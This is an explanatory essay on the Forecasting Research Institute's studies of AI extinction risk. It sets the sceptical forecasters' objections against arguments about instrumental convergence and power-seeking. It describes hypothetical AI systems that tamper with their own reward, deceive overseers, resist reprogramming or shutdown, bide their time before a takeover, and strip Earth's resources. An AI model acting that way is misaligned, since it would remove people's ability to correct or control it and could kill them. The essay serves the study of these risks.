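# Would a Powerful AI Bother to Wipe Out Humanity? The Sceptical Forecasters' Objections and the Replies

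## The extinction argument and the studies that recorded the objections

Human extinction is the most extreme danger that people attribute to artificial intelligence. They argue that a future AI system, or a whole population of them, could kill everyone. A newcomer to the subject will want to know why it would, since hardly anyone is trying to build a machine that hates people, and killing eight billion of them seems to require a lot of effort. Those who take the danger seriously answer that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to have a reason to kill them. An AI with almost any goal could get further with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, and humans hold the resources and can interfere.

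Many people find this argument unconvincing, including many with unusually good records at predicting world events. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score predictions, ran two studies in which such forecasters and a range of specialists estimated the probabilities of AI disasters and argued about their estimates for weeks. The typical skilled forecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 well below 1%, and the participants wrote down their reasons.

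### The argument in outline

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The difference can be mundane. For example, a system that developers train on users' ratings might aim for high ratings whether or not its answers help anybody. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore be very powerful and pursue goals nobody intended, which is worrying but gives it no obvious reason to harm people.

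The supposed reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain sub-goals because those sub-goals help with nearly everything. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI's report on the second study, lists acquiring resources, avoiding destruction and avoiding interference from other agents. An AI built to forecast the weather and one built to design antibiotics have unrelated goals, but both would do better with more computers and electricity, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. So each has a reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, although nobody gave it either aim.

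The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of this idea in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, where he also claimed that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both ideas to a wide readership.

None of this implies extinction by itself. An AI that seeks resources and security might bargain with people, ignore them, or take control and leave them alone. The extinction argument also requires that killing everyone would be worth the effort to such a system, or would happen as a side effect of something else it was doing. Much of the forecasters' doubt was about this last step, though they had doubts about the earlier ones too.

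### Catastrophe, takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

People use the words for AI disasters loosely, and the numbers from the two studies are easy to misread without the exact definitions.

The 2022 study defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as FRI's research director explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. At today's population, that threshold is about 800 million deaths, many times the toll of the Second World War, but most people would survive.

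Extinction means the death of all humans, but the 2022 study also counted any fall in the population to below 5,000. If 5,000 people survived in a single town or on a few remote islands, the outcome would not have counted as extinction, even if everyone else died.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. This differs from extinction because a takeover might kill everyone or no one. The 2023 study came close to asking about takeover when it asked participants by what year AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". But the question didn't say whether humans would have agreed to the change, and some participants told FRI they wouldn't necessarily regard it as bad.

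Existential catastrophe is the hardest of these terms to define. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of research on extinction risk, gives Bostrom's definition of an existential risk: one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a desirable future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is the same thing as human extinction. A world in which AIs rule forever over a living but powerless humanity could well count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

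The 2023 study defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly. It required either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. If AIs ran a rich world economy and kept 10 million people alive with no say in anything, that would not count as an existential catastrophe. One participant lowered a forecast for this kind of reason, after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. The headline figures from both studies are therefore about whether people survive, and give little information about who would be in charge.

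### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts on various threats to humanity, including AI researchers from leading laboratories but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

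The 59 questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put them into online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, as the economist Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and brought the two groups together in later stages. Each team wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and FRI offered prizes for good rationales.

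Paying people for accuracy was harder, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. FRI used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended for such questions a few months earlier. Participants earned more the more closely they predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. If everyone expects the others to think hard about the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts is to do the same.

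It is unknown whether that works for questions eighty years out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes an encouraging experiment. People whose pay depended on predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters were significantly more accurate than people who relied only on introspection, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcome. The review adds that the experiment differed from strict reciprocal scoring, and leaves open whether the method would do as well in other settings.

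The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 2.13% and 12%, a difference of between five and six times. The tournament's better-known extinction figures, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, cover every cause, and the 6% comes from the whole expert sample rather than the AI experts alone.

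Dividing each group's median forecast for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe roughly estimates the chance that a catastrophe would go on to become an extinction. The result is a little under one in five for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. Because these are close, most of the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts comes from how likely they thought AI was to kill people on a huge scale at all.

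Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive only partly explains the low figure. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Without the assumption, the same people gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction caused by AI. The estimate with the assumption is more than four times as high, but still small.

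The persuasion part of the tournament mostly failed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion with money on offer for good arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower risks. This supports the sceptical side less than it appears to, because superforecasters beat experts on that score by better predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

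### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics blamed the stalemate on participants not engaging properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI tested that explanation in its next study, which dealt only with AI. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them.

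The study had 22 participants in two groups of 11. FRI recruited the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

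The work took eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The pairs then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change how far the two sides disagree, and favoured those that would have answers by 2030.

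By the end of the study, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something close to a sceptical argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

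| Median forecast for 2100 | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| XPT: AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| XPT: AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) |
| 2023 study: AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% (sceptics) | 32% (concerned group) |
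| 2023 study: AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (concerned group) |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When FRI asked each side to summarise the other's best arguments, the summaries largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about pace. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

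The two groups disagreed most over the question in this report's title. FRI asked separately about three routes to extinction by 2100. For an AI that causes it intentionally, the concerned median was 12%, 600 times the sceptical median of 0.02%. For an AI that causes it by accident, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. For people who use AI to cause it on purpose, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, so the sceptics thought this route more likely than an AI causing extinction intentionally.

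Even so, the sceptics took the risk from AI seriously. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that at least one of a list of bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The list included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. Extinction is only part of that 30%, so the figure doesn't contradict the sceptics' tiny estimate for 2100, but the word "sceptic" can suggest that they were less worried than they were.

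### How much weight the numbers can bear

FRI picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how divided informed people are. The effect of this selection shows in the 2023 sceptics' final forecasts, which were lower than the median XPT superforecaster's even though their question covered collapse as well as extinction. Each group also had only eleven people, and forecasts varied widely within each, with final figures from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group. A study of this size can still bring out the forecasters' reasons, and this one did that well.

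The XPT had many participants, but their effort was uneven. Clancy reports that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on it, and treats its forecasts as the best available for biological disasters while allowing that they may be wrong. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), quotes a participant who thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. Another participant said that comments and messages declined over the months. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may partly reflect who signed up and who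 stayed.

The wording of a question can also change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a companion survey of the general public, FRI found that the median estimate of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". It would be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.38% and 0.12%, or perhaps even between either figure and 1%.

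Track records do not settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, although both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Rosenberg and colleagues, however, write of forecasting technological change over many decades that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well". Most of what researchers know about skilled forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition that helped establish the superforecasters' reputation, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas a question asked in 2022 about the year 2100 stays open for 78 years.

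## What the sceptical forecasters argued

Comparing track records does not settle who is right, so the sceptics' reasons matter more than their forecasts. Most of these concern the AI's motives. The sceptics in the 2023 study doubted that a powerful AI would want every human dead, or would go to the trouble of killing them all.

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants aliases, such as Gus, Flint, Blake and Ike. No single sceptic made every argument, but the arguments support one another and form a fairly coherent position.

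### Few goals require dead humans

Gus argued that a sentient AI could have any attitude to people, from benevolence through indifference to "absolute hatred", and saw no reason to assume it would have the motives that lead to extinction. Gus put the chance that such an AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that a few of the other sceptics would find even that high.

Much of the sceptics' argument was that an AI indifferent to people would have no particular wish to kill them. Gus doubted that "silicon life" would care about people at all, and such an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake imagined an AI that wanted only a quiet place and a few solar panels. Flint asked why an AI would bother to kill people who were irrelevant to it.

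An FRI moderator raised the obvious objection to Blake, which is instrumental convergence. Exploring the universe or creating beauty takes energy, so an AI with those aims would still want to gain resources and avoid damaging conflicts with rivals. Blake accepted that an AI would probably need some resources but saw no reason for it to want more without end. Living things reproduce, and their descendants need food and space, but an AI has no genes to pass on and might never die. It might therefore make a few backups, add some hardware and stop there.

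Blake also found the AI in the extinction story implausible, because it understands the world better than any person does yet uses that understanding to hoard resources for some petty purpose, like a "digital T-Rex". Blake had heard this called "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Blake's forecast allowed for a cunning AI with a narrow aim, but Blake thought such an AI would be unlike the most intelligent people and animals we know of. This amounts to doubting Bostrom's claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

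Eve's argument was more technical and came from Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex. In the best-known illustration of instrumental convergence, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI kills everyone to prevent interference and to use all of Earth's resources for paper clips. The goal has no upper limit, so more resources always mean a better score.

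Plakhov argued that engineers don't set goals like that. They use regularisation, a family of techniques that reward a system for finding small and simple solutions. A realistic goal would be to make a lot of paper clips with limited time and money. This is a bounded goal, meaning one that a system can fully or almost fully achieve with limited resources. The credit for extra paper clips levels off as the number rises, and the system loses credit for using more time and money. Suppose a billion clips earn 99.9% of the credit available for clips. Turning the rest of the planet into clips could then add at most 0.1%, and the penalties for the extra time and money would easily outweigh it. Plakhov thought such a system would still be unsafe, because it might steal, evade taxes or kill workers by ignoring safety rules, but it would have no reason to end the world.

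Other sceptics expected AI to pick up human values because people would train it on human data. One of these sceptics took it for granted that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, and would in most cases have been upset if it didn't. The same sceptic expected the AI to be at least somewhat pro-human, since it would descend from earlier AIs that had "grown up" among human goals and restrictions. So a forecaster can think extinction unlikely and still expect an AI takeover.

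Flint was less hopeful about an AI's values, and assumed that an AI, like any living thing, would want to control resources, including people. Such an AI would be more likely to subjugate people, or to kill a great many through carelessness, than to exterminate them. Extermination would make sense only if the AI saw people as having negative value, enough to justify a long and determined effort to remove them.

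Gus added several reasons why an AI might kill many people and then stop. It might prefer a smaller human population, or want the resources that the people it killed would have consumed. It might be testing its own powers, or fighting a war that ends when people surrender. Such reasoning helps explain why the sceptics' median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of people was about eight times their median forecast for existential catastrophe.

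The sceptics recognised that an AI indifferent to people could still kill them by accident. Ike pointed out that an AI could create a chemical or biological tool for some other purpose and accidentally kill everyone with it, much as humans have wiped out species without meaning to. Blake thought a superintelligence was unlikely to make the planet uninhabitable without noticing or caring, and said that such schemes sounded more like the work of a human Bond villain.

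### Violence and deception have costs

An AI with a reason to fight people would still have to consider what it could lose by fighting. Ash compared it to a predator, which chooses carefully what to attack and when, because a fight can injure it, takes time and energy, and means giving up other opportunities. Blake thought an AI would have easier ways to get what it wanted, and wrote, "One need not defeat humanity to use it." An AI that wanted more computers, for example, could pay people to build them.

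An AI that planned to turn on people would also have to hide its plans. Dean argued that deception takes up resources and complicates a system's behaviour, so a deceptive system would probably do its job worse than an honest one. Dean also expected people to catch any deceptive system that was not superintelligent. In Dean's view, much of what researchers call power-seeking is bad performance. Dean gave the example of a program that learns to stand still in a Mario game because that is the easiest way to keep a badly defined penalty low.

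Kim argued that an AI powerful enough to exterminate people would have little need to, because it would have little to fear from them. A weaker AI might have good reason to fear people but would be more likely to fail. Most attempts would therefore come from the systems least able to succeed. This is one of the sceptics' better arguments, because it works even if AI has no goodwill towards people.

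One sceptic raised a forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of worry about a period in which AIs exert more and more control over people but are not yet obviously superior to them. The sceptic compared this period to the Thucydides Trap, the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace an established one.

The sceptics also objected that nobody had shown these dangers in practice. They accepted that an AI might seek power for the reasons the theory gives, but in the spring of 2023 they saw arguments that this could happen and little evidence that it was likely. Blake listed earlier alarms that had sounded reasonable to many people at the time, including the population bomb, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. (Blake admitted that the jury was still out on nuclear war.)

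Blake also complained that the concerned group spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Other sceptical forecasters have added that someone who finds the case for AI extinction absurd will usually work on something else, while someone who finds it convincing may spend years improving it. The published arguments would then look one-sided whether or not the conclusion was true. This is a reason to discount the apparent strength of the case, but it doesn't show where the case goes wrong.

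### How the three objections fit together

From these doubts about motive came the sceptics' three main objections to the extinction argument.

The objection about resources is that an AI has better places than Earth to get them. Blake expected that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to harvest the kinds of energy that are abundant in the universe, without competing with people. Flint argued that an AI in a hurry should leave Earth quickly, because virtually all resources lie beyond it.

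Some forecasters objected that humans dominate other species without setting out to exterminate them. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and Claire said much the same about ants. Ike thought an advanced AI would have no more reason to see people as a threat than people have to see other animals as one.

The complexity objection is that the extinction story requires too many things to go wrong. Flint described a long causal chain in which people would need to suffer some of the worst possible outcomes at every step. Even if each step is possible, the whole chain might still be very improbable.

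If the objection about resources is right, an AI has little reason to take what people have. If the objection about other species is right, it has little reason to get rid of people for its own safety or convenience. The objection about complexity is that an AI that wanted people dead anyway would still have to escape human control, acquire the means to kill everyone and defeat whatever people did to stop it.

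Gus put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.5%. If that figure already includes the 15% chance that an AI would seek extinction, then becoming certain that an AI would have this motive, with everything else unchanged, would raise the forecast to about 3.3%, still far below the concerned group's median of 20%. This calculation is only illustrative, because Gus didn't say that the forecast came from multiplying probabilities in this way. But it suggests that a sceptic could concede the argument about motive and remain a sceptic, because of doubts about how soon such an AI will arrive and whether it could succeed.

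### What the sceptics expected instead

Rosenberg and colleagues analysed the sceptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out what the sceptics thought would happen if AI didn't kill everyone. One possibility was that AI would remain a tool and affect the world more like the internet than like a new species. Another was that AIs would act on their own but people or other AIs would keep them in check. James compared this to an immune system, with some AIs searching for misaligned ones and people serving as the killer T-cells. Kim thought AIs might have a selfish reason to help, since an AI that wanted to survive would want to stop anyone from building a deadlier one.

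The sceptics also thought that people and AI might develop together and gradually merge, which would make it hard to say whether AI had displaced humans. In their grimmest alternative, AI-related wars, mass deaths or economic disaster cause civilisation to collapse, but humanity recovers. The survivors then either control AI or choose not to develop it.

FRI also asked both groups how likely various outcomes were by 2100. It measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. For 2020 to 2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. Each figure in the table is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

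| Outcome by 2100, without extinction | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse it | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly without anyone intending it | 2.5% | 1% |
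| People develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The sceptics expected AI to change the world less than the concerned group did, for good as well as for ill. Their highest median probability went to a future in which powerful AI is in use and people are roughly as happy as they are now. The concerned group gave almost three times as much probability as the sceptics did to a future in which people's happiness is above 8 out of 10, and the sceptics gave about twice as much as the concerned group to the two miserable futures.

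This helps explain why the sceptics thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, yet gave a median date of 2450 for it to displace humans. Three of the eleven answered "never".

One reason they gave was that the last few per cent of tasks might matter a great deal, as the last difficult situations on the road have for self-driving cars. They also expected physical skill to lag behind reasoning. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers find it easier to build machines that reason than machines that move and handle objects as well as a small child does. An AI that could not act well in the physical world would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Two sceptics thought an AI could learn only so much from text, and said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. People also might not use powerful AI widely if it were too expensive or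 if societies decided against it.

The sceptical forecasters also doubted that AI would improve itself at runaway speed. Kim observed that many technologies help to make more of themselves without causing runaway growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and engineers use computer chips to design better chips. Kim also thought that a shortage of talent was not holding AI companies back. They employed a few hundred very able people in a world with millions, and could have hired far more if they had thought it worth the money. An AI researcher that cost as much as a human one might therefore change little, though Kim conceded that this argument would not apply to much cheaper AI researchers. Dean pointed out that data centres and chip factories take years to build, even if an AI has designed better machines to put in them.

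### Low forecasts from worried people

FRI divided its question about severe harms from AI over the next thousand years into three periods. The sceptics' median forecasts were 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for 2100 to 2200, and 20% for 2200 to 3023. The concerned group's medians for the same periods were 35%, 3% and 1%.

The sceptical figures work out at roughly 0.1% a year until 2200 and considerably less after that, whereas the concerned group thought that nearly all the danger fell in this century. The two groups' estimates were therefore much closer over the full thousand years, at 30% and 40%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. These figures don't show that the groups agreed about extinction in the long run, because FRI grouped the harms together for these longer periods and didn't ask about extinction separately.

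Blake thought the 2100 deadline made extinction forecasts especially hard to defend. Predicting extinction by then is like predicting that a car will crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1, when it might crash anywhere along the road or not at all. Blake also found it suspicious that the deadline was about one human lifetime away. An AI that never died would have no need to hurry, and could sterilise people slowly instead of killing them. Blake put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.2%. On another forecasting platform, Blake gave 4% for human extinction by 2200, although it isn't clear whether that figure was for AI alone.

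The sceptics still took the risk from AI seriously. Blake gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity by 2100, and thought governments should respond to a 1% chance exactly as they would to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried, and James thought that more worry made them more likely to fix the problem.

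Five of the eleven sceptics raised their forecasts during the eight weeks and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. One raised a forecast after deciding that people might come to depend on AI too much to keep it out of places where it could do harm. Another gave more weight to the fears of researchers who had helped to develop the technology. One who lowered a forecast expected new regulation to bring AI progress to a general halt.

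Another sceptic, whose forecast was among the lowest in the study, guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would lead them to change it, almost certainly upwards. The participant then thought that the forecast was probably already too low, raised it tenfold, and later revised it again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic". The final forecast was 0.0001%, a hundred times the original.

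## Why others expect conflict with almost any powerful AI

The sceptics thought an AI would need some special reason to kill everyone, but their opponents think it would do so unless it had a special reason not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answer objections in a long online supplement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near future.

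MIRI's *The problem* (2025) concedes that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. It argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most of the states of the world it could aim for would be "incompatible with human life". Riley, a member of the concerned group in the 2023 study, likewise thought that people would survive only if AI systems aimed at the "very narrow and delicate target" of keeping human civilisation going.

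If only a few possible goals are compatible with human survival, then a goal that nobody chose carefully will probably not be one of them. Much of the technical dispute is about whether we can predict what a real AI will do by counting possible goals.

### Three routes to extinction

The XPT teams' rationales, which Hadshar summarised with FRI, describe three basic ways an AI might come to kill everyone.

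An AI might kill people to remove a threat. One team's AI expert imagined a system that finds a way to tamper with its own reward, which would usually be easier than earning it. Anyone who noticed would want to reprogram the system or switch it off. The system would predict this, and could protect its reward only by making sure nobody could interfere.

Kim and Ike, two of the sceptics, doubted that a very powerful AI would have much to fear from people. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of their supplement, that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares had already asked "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" in the post *But why would the AI kill us?*

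Kim had also expected most attacks to come from weaker AIs, which would be more likely to fail. Pascal, from the concerned group, thought an AI capable of killing 60% of humanity and intent on killing everyone would be clever enough to wait until it was certain of success. But waiting could be dangerous for the AI if people or rival AIs grew stronger in the meantime.

An AI might also take resources that people need. One XPT team described a system that tries to push a numerical reward ever higher. The system would need more computing power as the number grew, and would eventually turn all the matter it could reach into computers. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if powerful AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people.

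The sceptics argued that space holds far more resources than Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can take both. Blake suggested that an AI would find it easier to use people than to defeat them, but in *Resources for Chapter 5* Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

Or an AI might change the environment without considering people. One XPT team imagined an AI that stops metal from corroding by removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Another noted that computers work best at lower temperatures than people do, so an AI that ran on huge banks of servers might cool the planet. A third thought rival AIs might fight over the future and wipe people out as a by-product.

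Very fast industrial growth is a more believable cause than some of these examples, which are far-fetched (an AI could presumably paint the metal). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Soares is too confident that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. But he accepts, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people.

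An AI needn't hate people to do any of this. Flint had argued that extermination would make sense only if an AI saw people as having negative value. But people who threaten an AI do have negative value to it because of what they might do to it, whatever else it thinks of them. And an AI that kills people as a side effect of taking their resources or spoiling their air needn't put any value on them at all.

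### Whether an AI could have enough

The AI that Blake imagined, with its quiet place and a few solar panels, seems to have little reason to do any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some wants can be fully satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Most people also want things they can't so easily get enough of, such as money or a better world, and would take more of them if it took little effort. Someone with one want that can be satisfied and another that can't still wants more overall.

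They expect an AI's goals to be mixed in the same way. Suppose an AI could get nearly everything it wanted with the output of a single nuclear power plant. If one of its goals were still unsatisfied, it would rather use the rest of the universe's resources on that goal than leave them unused. The goal needn't matter much to the AI, because its other goals don't need those resources. People could also benefit from this if one of the unsatisfied goals were a slight concern for them.

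Even an AI with a single, simple goal might never finish. If its only goal were to paint a particular car red, it could always do more to make sure that the car really was red, and could build defences so that nobody ever painted it blue. An AI that could finish might still need a whole solar system to do so. It would start on Earth, and the most direct way to get the rest of the solar system might be to mine Earth until nobody could live here.

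An AI designed to do no more than it must might still build a more energetic AI, or turn itself into one. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. The person would take it and never have to work again. *Can we just make it lazy?* concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium," using researchers' term for systems that settle for a good enough result.

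Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would want a lazy AI, since a tenacious one makes more money. They predict that penalising an AI in training for working too hard would produce a "surface patch" that wouldn't last once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. This prediction is about systems that nobody has built, and they say their analogies simplify reasons that are harder to convey. The servant argument also depends on a lazy AI not minding how much its servant did. An AI whose goal penalised it for everything its creations used up would have a reason not to build a servant.

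### Eve, Wesley and the extra paper clip

Rosenberg and colleagues print a more technical exchange on the same question between two participants in the 2023 study. Eve had posted Andrei Plakhov's argument that a bounded goal, with penalties for time and cost, would give an AI no reason to end the world. Plakhov had anticipated the objection that a clever system would find some perverse way around the penalties. Plakhov thought that defining cost precisely is about as hard as defining a paper clip, and that engineers would rule out perverse readings of both.

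Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that machine-learning researchers who worry about AI mostly worry that it won't care what we meant, not that it will misunderstand its orders.

The post asked whether almost any realistic version of these penalties would defeat the argument from instrumental convergence. Wesley said no, citing a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). According to Wesley, the theorem covers satisficers and systems that choose at random among their better options.

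Eve wasn't persuaded, because the paper didn't mention regularisation and seeking power in some technical sense seemed very different from killing everyone to make one more paper clip. At worst, she thought, such a system would take the harmful shortcuts that Plakhov had already conceded. Wesley answered that the omission didn't matter. The theorem applies to any procedure that depends on the expected utility of different plans, which is the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. A goal whose rewards level off still gives every plan an expected utility.

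Wesley thought the disagreement about shortcuts, such as theft and ignoring safety rules, was more interesting, and suspected that they differed from world-ending behaviour only in how powerful the system was. If a system takes what it needs and disregards the people in its way, a sufficiently powerful one could leave people with very little control over their surroundings. "No infinities needed," Wesley wrote, and compared this to what happened to other human species when *Homo sapiens* emerged.

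When FRI asked the sceptics for the other side's best arguments, Eve listed the claim that instrumental convergence is "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". The theorem helps show what those preconditions might be.

### What Turner and Tadepalli proved

Turner and Tadepalli begin with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose his goal gives 10 points to one ending, 5 to another and 0 to the third. There are six ways to assign these scores.

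| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is best for Pac-Man in four of the six cases, because it leaves two endings open and death leaves only one. Turner and Tadepalli count keeping options open as seeking power, so in this sense seeking power is best for most of Pac-Man's possible goals.

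The proof generalises the count. It starts with a way of making decisions that depends on adjustable settings, such as a list of scores, and takes the settings that lead to the smaller group of outcomes. In Pac-Man, these are the two lists that make death best. Swapping death's score with either the apple's or the cherry's makes survival best. The two lists therefore produce four new ones, all different, so the lists that favour survival outnumber the others by at least two to one. If every setting that favours the smaller group produces a hundred settings that favour the larger one, again all different, the ratio is at least a hundred to one.

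Turner and Tadepalli call decision-making of this kind "retargetable". A 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues applied only to systems that choose the best possible course of action. The newer theorem also covers many that don't, including some that learn by trial and error, but it doesn't cover a program that chooses death whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game about exploring a temple full of traps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one who stays, so most ways of scoring the final screen favour leaving. But an early game-playing AI called DQN never learned to leave the first room, and changing the scores could not have made it do so. They infer that better learning methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power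 in the real world. They describe part of this reasoning as speculation, and say that their results don't prove that anyone will build such an agent.

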